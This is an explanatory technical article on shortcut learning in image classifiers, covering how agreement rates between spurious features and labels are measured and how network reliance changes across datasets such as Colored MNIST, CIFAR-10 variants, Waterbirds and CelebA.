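# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: how strongly a spurious feature must correlate with the label before networks rely on it

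## What a shortcut is and how the strength of a correlation is measured

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not define it. In image classification, where a network assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, that feature is often the background, a colour, a texture, or a mark from the camera or scanner. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how such networks fail when the cow stands on a beach. To study how strong the correlation must be before a network relies on the feature, researchers often use datasets in which the feature matches the label in about 95 percent of the images or more.

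The cow is the core feature because it defines the label. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label but does not define it. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by changing the feature and asking whether the label should change with it. Moving a cow from grass to a beach should not change its label, so grass is spurious. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained network uses to decide. Many authors treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, but the distinction is useful because a network can ignore a spurious feature in its training data.

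Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. Grass clearly fits the first two definitions, but fits the third less clearly.

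Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network to minimise its average loss over the training set. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Every image counts equally, and the average includes no penalty for using grass. Developers usually miss the problem in testing because they split one collection at random into training and test images, so both sets contain the same association. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes.

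### The agreement rate

The agreement rate, p, is the share of training images in which the spurious feature points to the correct label. Suppose a dataset has 500 images of cows, mostly on grass, and 500 images of camels, mostly on sand. If p is 95 percent, the background points to the correct animal in 950 of the 1,000 images.

| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 | 500 |
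| Camels | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The 950 images in which the ground matches the animal are the majority images, and the other 50 are the minority images. Some papers, including *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), call these groups "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting".

A classifier that looked only at the ground would score 95 percent on this dataset and on any new one with the same mix. It would get every majority image right and every minority image wrong. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use this split as their reference case of a fully spurious predictor. The classifier's accuracy on any two-class test set equals the agreement rate of that test set. It would score 50 percent where the ground carries no information, and 5 percent where 95 percent of the cows stand on sand and 95 percent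 of the camels on grass. Learning to recognise the animal would let it classify only 50 more of the 1,000 training images correctly.

The agreement rate does not measure how easily a network can extract the feature from the image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and treat it as a separate quantity. A background that fills most of the picture may be more available than a small animal in front of it, regardless of how often each agrees with the label.

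### Converting it to a correlation coefficient

Many papers state the strength as a correlation. With two balanced classes, the label can be written as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Both variables then average zero and have a variance of one, so their correlation coefficient is the average of their product. The product is +1 in a share p of the images and −1 in the rest, so the correlation is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

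| Agreement rate p | Correlation coefficient | Minority images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 500 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 50 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Near the top of the scale, a small rise in the coefficient can mean a large proportional drop in minority images. Between 95 and 99 percent, the coefficient rises by only 0.08, while the number of minority images falls to a fifth. These are the only training images that a ground-only rule misclassifies.

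The formula also requires balanced data, which real datasets often lack. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is used to test whether networks judge hair colour by gender. *SAGE* (2026) lists its training groups: 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. Women make up 94 percent of the blond portraits, but predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right for only 55 percent of all the images, because the people without blond hair divide almost evenly between women and men. The correlation coefficient is about 0.31, whereas 2p − 1 would give 0.10. Neither p nor the coefficient shows that one group, blond men, is very rare.

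An overall p can be misleading when the correlation differs between classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares two versions of a dataset of 1,000 synthetic images, in which the brightness of a small square defines the class and the brightness of the background is spurious. In the symmetric version, p was 98 percent in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the background was uninformative within one class and 98 percent uniform in the other, which works out to an overall p of 74 percent. A network trained on the asymmetric version classified only 12 percent of its worst group correctly, much less than one would expect from a mild association spread evenly across both classes.

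Chance agreement between the feature and the label is lower when there are more than two classes. Biased MNIST, a dataset by Bahng and colleagues, places handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and ties one colour to each of the ten digits. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) explains that a setting of 0.99 means that 99 percent of the images have the colour of their digit, and 0.1 means that the colours are uniform. Chance agreement is therefore 10 percent, and p = 50 percent is a strong association. At that level, half of all sevens have the seven's colour and the other nine colours share the remaining half, so the matching colour is nine times as common as any other. A rule that used only colour would be right 50 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

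The correlation coefficient between "this is a seven" and "this has the seven's colour" is (p − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C), where C is the number of classes. For two classes it reduces to 2p − 1. For ten classes at p = 50 percent it is 0.44, which a two-class dataset reaches at p = 72 percent. The coefficient is zero when p = 1/C, or 0.1 for ten classes. *RC2020 Report* (2021), an attempt to reproduce the work of Bahng and colleagues, describes a setting of 0 as completely unbiased, but at 0 a digit never has its own colour, so the colour rules out one answer. The report's unbiased test set correctly uses 0.1.

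### Clashing symbols

The same symbol can mean different things in different papers. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use λ for the share of majority images, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use it for the share of minority images. λ = 0.9 in the first paper and λ = 0.1 in the second therefore both describe an agreement rate of 90 percent. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) uses no symbol and gives the minority share as a percentage, from 0.5 to 5.

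The letter ρ is more confusing, because statisticians commonly use it for a correlation coefficient. Hermann and colleagues use it for the probability that a feature points to the correct label, which is p. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, uses it for 2p − 1. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) lists values from 0.95 to 0.995 as levels of correlation, but they are shares of images. For two balanced classes, "correlation 0.95" can therefore mean 50 minority images per 1,000 if it is a share, or 25 if it is a coefficient, since p is then 97.5 percent. Confusing the two conventions always changes the minority count by a factor of two.

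### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how much a network's decisions follow the spurious feature when it conflicts with the core feature. Overall accuracy cannot measure reliance because majority images dominate the average. The most common solution is to group the test images by label and spurious feature, which gives four groups for cows and camels, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network performs worst.

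The figures can differ widely, as they do for Delzer and Bender's symmetric dataset. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 800 of the 1,000 images, and only 16 of those 800 were minority images.

- On the training set it scored 100 percent in every group.
- On the 200 validation images, which had the same association, it scored 97.5 percent.
- On a test set with equal groups it scored 51.1 percent, and 1.8 percent in its worst group.

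The network fitted the 16 exceptions perfectly in training without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, so worst-group accuracy has to be measured on images it was not trained on. Each group also needs enough of these images. The validation set had only two per minority group, so the accuracy for each of those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

A related approach reports accuracy separately for images in which the features agree and images in which they conflict. *Learning from Failure* (2020) has one table for unbiased test images and another for conflicting images alone. A low score on conflicting images does not by itself prove that the network relies on the shortcut, because those images may be harder, so it matters how the network scores on agreeing images of the same class.

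Some measures show which feature a network's decisions follow, as well as whether those decisions are correct. Li and colleagues check whether the network gives the same label to two images that match in one feature and differ in the other. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and a network that follows only the spurious feature gets 1. Hermann and colleagues test the network on every combination of the two features and measure how closely its decisions follow each one. They subtract the core feature's figure from the spurious feature's, then subtract the same difference for the best possible classifier. The core feature in their data is imperfect, so even an ideal classifier would use the spurious feature to some extent, and the second subtraction avoids counting that as a fault.

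A network can also encode a feature without using it much. Qiu and colleagues retrain only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data, then check whether the new layer can classify images by the core feature. If it can, the network had already encoded that feature, even if its original decisions hardly used it.

The remaining method changes the test set as a whole. A balanced test set removes the association (p = 50 percent for two classes, 10 percent for ten), and an inverted one reverses it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested networks trained at p = 95 percent on both kinds of set and on the original test images. In one task, the networks had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones when most low digits had thin strokes and most high digits had thick ones. The score was the probability that a network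 ranked a random high digit above a random low one, so chance was 50 percent. The uncorrected baseline scored 96 percent on the original test set, 95 on the balanced one and 88 on the inverted one, so stroke thickness would have seemed hardly to matter if they had used only the balanced set.

With several classes, inverting the correlation means reassigning the backgrounds among them. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated pictures of four dog breeds, each tied to its own background in 97 percent of one training set and 87 percent of another. In the easiest test, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to a different breed in training. The remaining 3 or 13 percent of the training images show all the breeds on the same neutral background, so these exceptions lack the helpful cue but do not contain a misleading one. An agreement rate does not distinguish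 exceptions that lack the cue from exceptions that contain a misleading one.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

The question of how strong the association must be before a network relies on it can mean three things. One is how strong it must be for the network to give the spurious feature any weight at all. The network may still classify a cow on sand as a cow, but with a lower score than the same cow on grass. Changing the ground while keeping the animal fixed would reveal this effect, even though accuracy might not change.

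Another is when the spurious feature decides conflicts, so that the cow on sand comes out as a camel. Conflicting images measure that directly.

The third is when accuracy on new data falls, and this depends on the new data as much as on the network. A classifier that uses only the ground keeps its accuracy on photographs with the same 95 percent agreement but loses nearly all of it on an inverted test set. Li proved in a two-feature model that the three need not coincide. A claim that networks ignore a background below some value of p is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the three its author measured and, if it was accuracy on new data, the agreement rate of the test set.

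## Coloured digits with noisy labels: colour against shape

In the cow and camel example, the animal always determines the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset in which neither feature is fully reliable. Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and turns it into a two-class task in three steps:

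1. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 get the other.
2. A random 25 percent of the labels flip to the wrong class.
3. Each digit gets a colour, red or green, that depends on the label after flipping. The colour matches this label in 80 percent of one training set, 90 percent of the other, and 10 percent of the test set.

Digit shape is the core feature, but because of the flipped labels it predicts the final label correctly in only 75 percent of the images. Colour is the spurious feature. Its agreement rate is 85 percent over the two training sets combined, so it predicts the label better than shape does in training. The test set reverses the correlation between colour and label.

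The errors of shape and colour are independent of each other, which fixes how often each combination occurs:

| Shape points to the label | Colour points to the label | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| No | No | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5 percent of the training images, and colour matches the given label in about two thirds of those. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to always go by colour, which scores 85 percent on the training set and 10 percent on the test set. Using only shape would score 75 percent on both.

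Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small fully connected network ten times on the two training sets combined. With standard training, it averaged 87.4 percent accuracy in training and 17.1 percent on the test set. A network given only greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5 and 73.0 percent, close to the 75 percent ceiling, so the digits were not too hard to read. The two training sets differ in how strongly colour predicts the label because the paper's method, invariant risk minimisation, is designed to find a rule that works equally well in both. Networks trained this way scored 66.9 percent on the test set.

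Standard training scores higher than the colour rule in both training and testing. No rule based only on shape and colour can be expected to exceed 85 percent in training, so the network had probably memorised some images in which the colour did not match the label. Its test score still means that it followed the colour in roughly nine images out of ten. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and came much closer to the colour rule, with 84.9 percent in training and 10.5 percent on the test set.

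### When the shortcut takes over in a two-feature model

Li derived the conditions for this behaviour in a model with two features and no images. The label, the core feature and the shortcut each take the value +1 or −1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum, with weight k on the core feature and weight s on the shortcut. Logistic regression fits the weights by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the weighted sum multiplied by the correct label. m is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss shrinks as m grows. Li adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2)(k² + s²), which discourages large weights.

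The classifier's behaviour depends only on k + s, the strength of its answer when the features agree, and k − s, the strength in favour of the core feature when they conflict. The core feature decides conflicts when k − s is positive, and the shortcut decides them when it is negative.

Suppose first that the core feature is always right. Majority images, a share p of the total, then have m = k + s, and minority images have m = k − s. Training minimises

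p · log(1 + e^(−(k+s))) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^(−(k−s))) + (λ/2)(k² + s²).

The penalty can also be written as (λ/4)[(k + s)² + (k − s)²], so the sum and the difference can be optimised separately. Starting from zero, increasing either one reduces the loss, at a rate of p/2 for the sum and (1 − p)/2 for the difference. The penalty has zero slope at that point, so both end up positive. If p is above 50 percent, the sum ends up larger because increasing it reduces the loss on more images. A sum larger than the difference means s is positive, and a positive difference means k is larger than s.

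The shortcut therefore gets some weight at any agreement rate between 50 and 100 percent, but never enough to outweigh the core feature. The classifier makes no errors on any test set, including one where the shortcut is inverted. For example, at p = 95 percent and λ = 0.1, the weights are about 1.25 for the core feature and 0.84 for the shortcut. The classifier's confidence in the correct label is 89 percent when the features agree and 60 percent when they conflict.

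The result changes when the core feature is noisy. Let c be the share of images in which it points to the correct label, and let its errors be independent of the shortcut's. There are now two kinds of conflicting image:

- In a share c(1 − p) of all images, the core feature is right and the shortcut is wrong. These images push k − s up.
- In a share p(1 − c), the shortcut is right and the core feature is wrong. These push k − s down.

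The difference between the two shares is c − p. If c is larger, k − s is positive and the core feature determines the classifier's answer, but if p is larger, k − s is negative and the shortcut determines it on every image. The switch happens where the two features are equally correlated with the label in training, whatever the strength of the penalty.

Whether switching to the shortcut does harm depends on the test set. After the switch, the classifier's accuracy equals how often the shortcut agrees with the label in the test data, while a rule based on the core feature would score c. The classifier does worse than that rule only if the shortcut is less reliable than the core feature at test, and worse than chance only if the shortcut's test correlation is negative. In Li's example, the core feature was right in 77.5 percent of cases and the shortcut was right in 90 percent of the training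 data. A classifier that followed the shortcut would beat the core rule by 7.5 percentage points if the shortcut were right in 85 percent of test cases, but would be wrong in 65 percent of them if the shortcut were right in only 35 percent.

### Checking the model against the digits

In Colored MNIST, shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. Colour has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training sets, an average of 0.7, and −0.8 in the test set. Because colour's average correlation in training is higher than shape's, the model predicts that a network will follow colour whenever the two disagree. Test accuracy should then be 10 percent, compared with 75 percent from shape alone.

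Sampling luck is unlikely to change this. Li also calculated how likely a learner that must choose between the pure shape rule and the pure colour rule is to pick the colour rule from a limited sample. When the correlations differ by 0.2, the probability is at least 95 percent with 600 images. The real training data are far larger. *Fishr* (2021) describes training on batches of 25,000 images, each containing half of the dataset.

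A useful check is to train on data where colour is the weaker feature. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) did this by holding out each of the three sets in turn and training a small convolutional network on the other two. When the training data include the set with reversed colours, that set cancels most or all of the colour correlation in the other, so the model predicts that the network will rely on shape.

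| Colour agreement in the two training sets | Average colour correlation | Colour agreement in the test set | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 0.7 | 10% | 10% | 17.1% (Arjovsky and colleagues), 10.5% (*Invariant Risk Minimization Games*), 10.0% (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) |
| 80% and 10% | −0.1 | 90% | 75% | 72.7% (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) |
| 90% and 10% | 0.0 | 80% | 75% | 73.2% (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) |

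The predictions hold on both sides of the switch. However, the averages of −0.1 and 0 are far below the predicted switch point of 0.5, so these results do not show that real networks switch at that value.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues came closer to the switch point in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). They had already reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features, using squared error instead of logistic loss. With the original settings, the best predictor outputs 0.89 in favour of the shared answer when shape and colour agree, and 0.31 in favour of colour when they conflict. Shape keeps some weight and lowers the predictor's confidence when the two conflict, but it never changes the answer. The shortcut has the same limited role when the core feature is perfect.

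Kamath and colleagues then made shape the better feature, so that it matched the label in 90 percent of images, while colour matched it in 80 percent of one training set and 75 percent of the other. The best predictor in the two-feature model now follows shape whenever the features disagree, and its squared-error loss on a test set with reversed colours is 0.28. They also trained 100 real networks on coloured digits with these settings and randomly chosen hyperparameters. The network that best fitted the training data had a loss of about 0.5 on the reversed test set, the same as a predictor that always outputs zero. Real networks can therefore do much worse than the two-feature model, even when that model favours shape. Greater reliance on colour would explain this, but so would memorising noisy labels and then giving confident wrong answers, and we can't tell which happened from the loss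 alone.

### What the model leaves out

Li's classifier is linear and receives the two features ready-made, whereas a network has to extract them from pixels. Li's model also treats both features as equally easy to read, so swapping their agreement rates would swap their weights. In an image, one inked pixel is enough to reveal the colour, but the shape depends on many pixels at once. Colour also affects how the shape appears in the input. Arjovsky and colleagues gave their network a red and a green channel, so a red seven and a green seven activated different inputs, and the network had to learn that they were the same digit. A later section covers how far such differences in ease can outweigh reliability.

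The results also depend on the kind of image. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* tested coloured versions of other datasets where a rule using only the core feature would again score 75 percent. Standard training scored 10.0 percent on simple drawn shapes but 22.5 percent on pictures of clothes.

The model also assumes that the two features make independent errors, and it cannot memorise individual images. These simplifications matter most when the core feature is perfect. Li proved that a shortcut can then never determine the model's prediction, however strongly it correlates with the label, but neural networks trained on clean labels do follow shortcuts.

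### Clean labels: colour at 95 to 99.5 percent

*Learning from Failure* varies how strongly colour correlates with the label on MNIST digits with clean labels. The ten classes are the digits, each paired with its own colour. Minority images get one of the other nine colours. The network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 100 units, and each result is an average of three runs. In the balanced test set, the colour matches the digit in 10 percent of images.

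| Agreement rate p | Minority images in 60,000 | Accuracy on the balanced test set | Accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 3,000 | 77.6% | 75.2% |
| 98% | about 1,200 | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| 99% | about 600 | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| 99.5% | about 300 | 35.3% | 28.2% |

The same network scored 96.4 percent when it was trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label. At p = 95 percent it had already lost about 19 points on the balanced test set, although shape reliably indicated the digit in every training image. Difficult digits cannot explain the loss, because the two accuracy columns together imply that the network correctly classified almost 100 percent of the images with matching colours at every setting.

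The decline is gradual, with accuracy on the balanced test set falling roughly 12 to 15 points each time the number of minority images is halved. Li's model would still predict an abrupt switch if its core feature were slightly noisy, to match the 3.6 percent of digits that even a network trained without the colour link misreads. Accuracy on conflicting images would drop from near its maximum to zero at about p = 96.4 percent. The measured accuracy is already down to 75 percent before that point and is still 28 percent well after it. The networks use colour for some conflicting images and shape for others, which a linear classifier with two binary features cannot do.

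Label noise probably explains much of the difference between this dataset and Colored MNIST. With 25 percent of labels flipped and colour matching the label in 85 percent of training images, networks trained the standard way followed colour in nearly all images where it conflicted with shape. With clean labels and colour matching in 95 percent, they still classified three quarters of the conflicting images correctly. The comparison is inexact because one task has two classes and the other ten, but it agrees with Li's result that networks rely on weaker shortcuts when the core feature is less reliable.

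The percentages are also approximate. *CosFairNet* (2024) counts the images whose colour conflicts with their label in a version with 55,000 training images at the same four settings. At the nominal 95 percent, 2,449 images conflict, so the true agreement rate is 95.5 percent. At 99.5 percent, 249 conflict. All four counts are about nine tenths of their nominal values, as expected if the minority images were coloured at random from all ten colours and about a tenth received the matching colour by chance.

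*Learning from Failure* also swapped the roles of the two features at p = 99 percent. With colour as the label and the digit as the spurious feature, accuracy on the balanced test set was 99.97 percent, compared with 100 percent for a network trained without the correlation. The paper calls such a correlation "benign" and one that lowers accuracy "malignant". The agreement rate is the same in both directions, so it alone does not determine whether a network relies on a spurious feature.

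The two cases also differ during training. When colour is the spurious feature, the loss on majority images falls quickly to almost zero, while the loss on minority images rises at first and falls only later. When the digit is the spurious feature, the two loss curves are almost indistinguishable. This suggests that in the colour case the network learns the colour rule first and then has to correct it using the minority images, which number only about 600 at p = 99 percent.

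The same paper also reports the sweep on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as animals and vehicles. The spurious feature was a type of image corruption, such as snow, fog or blockiness from compression. Accuracy on the balanced test set was 80.0 percent without the correlation, 45.2 percent at p = 95 percent, and 30.2, 22.7 and 17.9 percent at the three higher settings. At p = 95 percent, the correlation lowered accuracy by 35 points on the photographs, compared with 19 on the digits.

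### Coloured borders from 50 to 100 percent

Neither sweep in *Learning from Failure* goes below 95 percent. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, covered a wider range by adding a four-pixel coloured border to CIFAR-10 photographs. Each class has its own border colour, which a training image gets with probability p; otherwise it gets one of the other nine at random. They trained a six-layer convolutional network for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on photographs without borders.

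| Agreement rate p | Correlation coefficient | Minority images per 1,000 | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 500 | 78.2% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 200 | 74.8% |
| 95% | 0.94 | 50 | 58.5% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 10.2% |

Only the experiment at 95 percent was repeated. Its results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across four random seeds, so the difference of 3.4 points between 50 and 80 percent could be largely chance. The later drops of 16 and 48 points are too large to be explained that way. The table also has no result at p = 10 percent, where the border would carry no information, so it does not show how much accuracy the network had already lost at 50 percent.

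A test without borders measures how well the network recognises the object when the shortcut is missing. Unlike a test with conflicting colours, it doesn't show which feature the network would follow when features conflict. Every training image had a border, so some of the errors may also come from the unfamiliar appearance of the test images.

The score at p = 100 percent is essentially chance. With no minority images, nothing in the training data penalises a network for using only the border. Li's theorem for a perfect core feature applies only below p = 100 percent, but the same formula gives the two features equal weight at that value. The linear classifier would therefore still classify every image correctly without the shortcut, whereas the real network had learned almost nothing about the objects that it could use without the border.

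Most of the accuracy loss in the border experiment occurs between 95 and 100 percent, with no measurements in between. The digit sweep covers part of that gap, and its accuracy on the balanced test set fell by more than half between 95 and 99.5 percent. So with clean labels, a small number of exceptions can greatly affect how much a network learns about the core feature.

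## Waterbirds and the custom of testing at 95 percent

Waterbirds is one of the most widely used datasets for studying spurious features in photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it as a two-class task in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious feature. They made the pictures in three steps:

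1. They took bird photographs from CUB, a collection covering 200 species, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards as waterbirds. All other species became landbirds.
2. They cut each bird out of its original background, using outlines supplied with the collection.
3. They pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

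In the Waterbirds training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of the landbirds appear on land. The paper that introduced the dataset gives no reason for choosing 95 percent. It does explain why the validation and test sets split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds: the dataset is small, and a 95 percent split would have left too few images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy reliably.

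Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists the size of each training group and the test accuracy of a network after standard training:

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

Of the 4,795 images, 240 are minority images, so the agreement rate is 95 percent. The correlation coefficient is 0.87, slightly below the 0.90 of a balanced dataset with the same agreement rate, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

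This imbalance also makes land backgrounds more informative than water backgrounds. In the training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land, but waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only about 6 to 1 on water. For a network that uses the background, land is therefore stronger evidence of a landbird than water is of a waterbird. This may partly explain why accuracy is lowest for waterbirds on land, although that group also has the fewest training images.

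### Why papers report different accuracies

Kumar's network had an average accuracy of 85.8 percent, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 97.3 percent. Most of this difference comes from how they calculated the average. Kumar counted every test image equally, and half of them have a misleading background. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, so the two minority groups made up 5 percent of the average. With the same weights, Kumar's four group accuracies average 97.0 percent.

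Worst-group accuracy does not depend on these weights, but it varies even more. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) report two of the higher figures, while *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) reports a much lower one. All of the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and had been pretrained, which usually means trained earlier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

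| Standard training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One epoch (Sagawa and colleagues) | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights (Sagawa and colleagues) | 21.3% |
| Settings chosen to limit overfitting (Zhang and colleagues) | 34.4% (one minority group) |
| Training to convergence (Kumar) | 57.3% |
| 300 epochs (Sagawa and colleagues) | 60.0% |
| Settings with the best worst-group validation accuracy (Sagawa and colleagues) | 63.7% |
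| Last epoch of a fixed schedule (Alavi) | 74.1% |
| Settings tuned on the validation set (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of their 63.7 percent figure at 1.9 points, so chance cannot explain a range this wide. In their results, accuracy on the worst group depended heavily on how closely the network fit the exceptions in its training data. After one epoch, the network classified only 7.1 percent of its worst training group correctly, so it was relying almost entirely on the background. After 300 epochs, it correctly classified every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and 60 percent of new images in its worst group. The strong penalty kept the network from fitting the exceptions, and its accuracy on the worst group was low in both training and testing.

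This probably helps explain the low figure from Zhang and colleagues, who were studying attacks that reveal whether a particular image was in the training set. Such attacks work better on networks that overfit, so the researchers deliberately trained networks that did not. They also trained comparison networks on random halves of the data, each with only about 28 waterbirds on land. If their 34.4 percent comes from a network trained on half the data, having fewer waterbirds on land to learn from would have lowered it further.

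A network can fit exceptions by memorising them, and Kumar looked for signs of this by blurring the training images. The blur changed the network's prediction for about 70 percent of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3 percent of landbirds on land and 3.5 percent of waterbirds on water. Kumar concluded that the network had memorised the minority images, which made its predictions for them fragile. However, blurring removes fine detail and keeps colour and coarse structure, so it probably obscures the bird more than the background. A network that recognised birds by their details would also start predicting from the background once those details were gone. The test therefore doesn't distinguish memorising images from recognising birds by features that blurring removes. Kumar ran it on only one network.

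### Last-layer retraining

Low worst-group accuracy could mean that the network never learned to recognise the bird, or that it learned to but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities by retraining only the last layer. The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The method has three steps:

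1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the original data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which all four groups are the same size.

They took the balanced images from the validation set, keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. They repeated the fit with ten random draws and averaged the weights.

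| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| After last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The new layer could have used information about the bird only if the earlier layers had encoded it, so at p = 95 percent the network had learned the core feature but underweighted it. The drop in average accuracy is expected because these averages weight each group by its share of the training set, and the background is a useful clue for most training images.

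The method also benefits from new data. The validation set has about 1,200 images and splits the waterbirds equally between backgrounds, so it contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on reused training images worked less well than using new ones. This makes sense if the network already fits its training images almost perfectly, because it is then hard to tell from them which internal features work on new pictures.

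In a second experiment, which needed no retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with different agreement rates and tested each network on the usual test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| p = 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| p = 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
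| p = 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising p from 50 to 100 percent lowered accuracy by 54 points on the usual pictures but by less than one point on pictures with grey backgrounds. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds well when the background was grey.

The last row shows that a low score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. The network in that row could not have learned any association with the scenes, yet it did about as badly on the usual pictures as the one trained at 95 percent, presumably because real backgrounds were unfamiliar to it. The network trained at 50 percent is the better baseline because it had seen both kinds of scene.

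Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When a waterbird stands in a forest, the bird and the forest push the scores in opposite directions, and the larger contribution determines the prediction. Li's two-feature model works the same way, except that its features have a fixed strength. In photographs, some birds are clearer than others and some forests more typical, so the background can determine the prediction in some pictures but not in others. This would explain why accuracy on conflicting images can fall gradually as p rises, rather than switching abruptly as it does in Li's model.

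Pretraining probably helped, because a network trained on ImageNet can already distinguish many animals. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a similar test without pretraining. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image, and the core feature was a harder picture in the bottom half. At p = 95 and 99 percent, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100 percent, the original networks scored 0 percent in their worst group. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck.

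Alavi found a case where retraining the last layer fails even at 95 percent. The task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label in 95 percent of the 8,000 training images, independently of the others. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch scored 99.2 percent on ordinary test images and 0 percent in its worst group. A majority vote of the four cues would score 99.3 percent, so learning to recognise the animals could have improved accuracy very little. Retraining the last layer on images with randomised cues raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0 percent, while retraining the whole network on them raised it to 71.3 percent. Alavi concluded that the original network had never encoded the animals.

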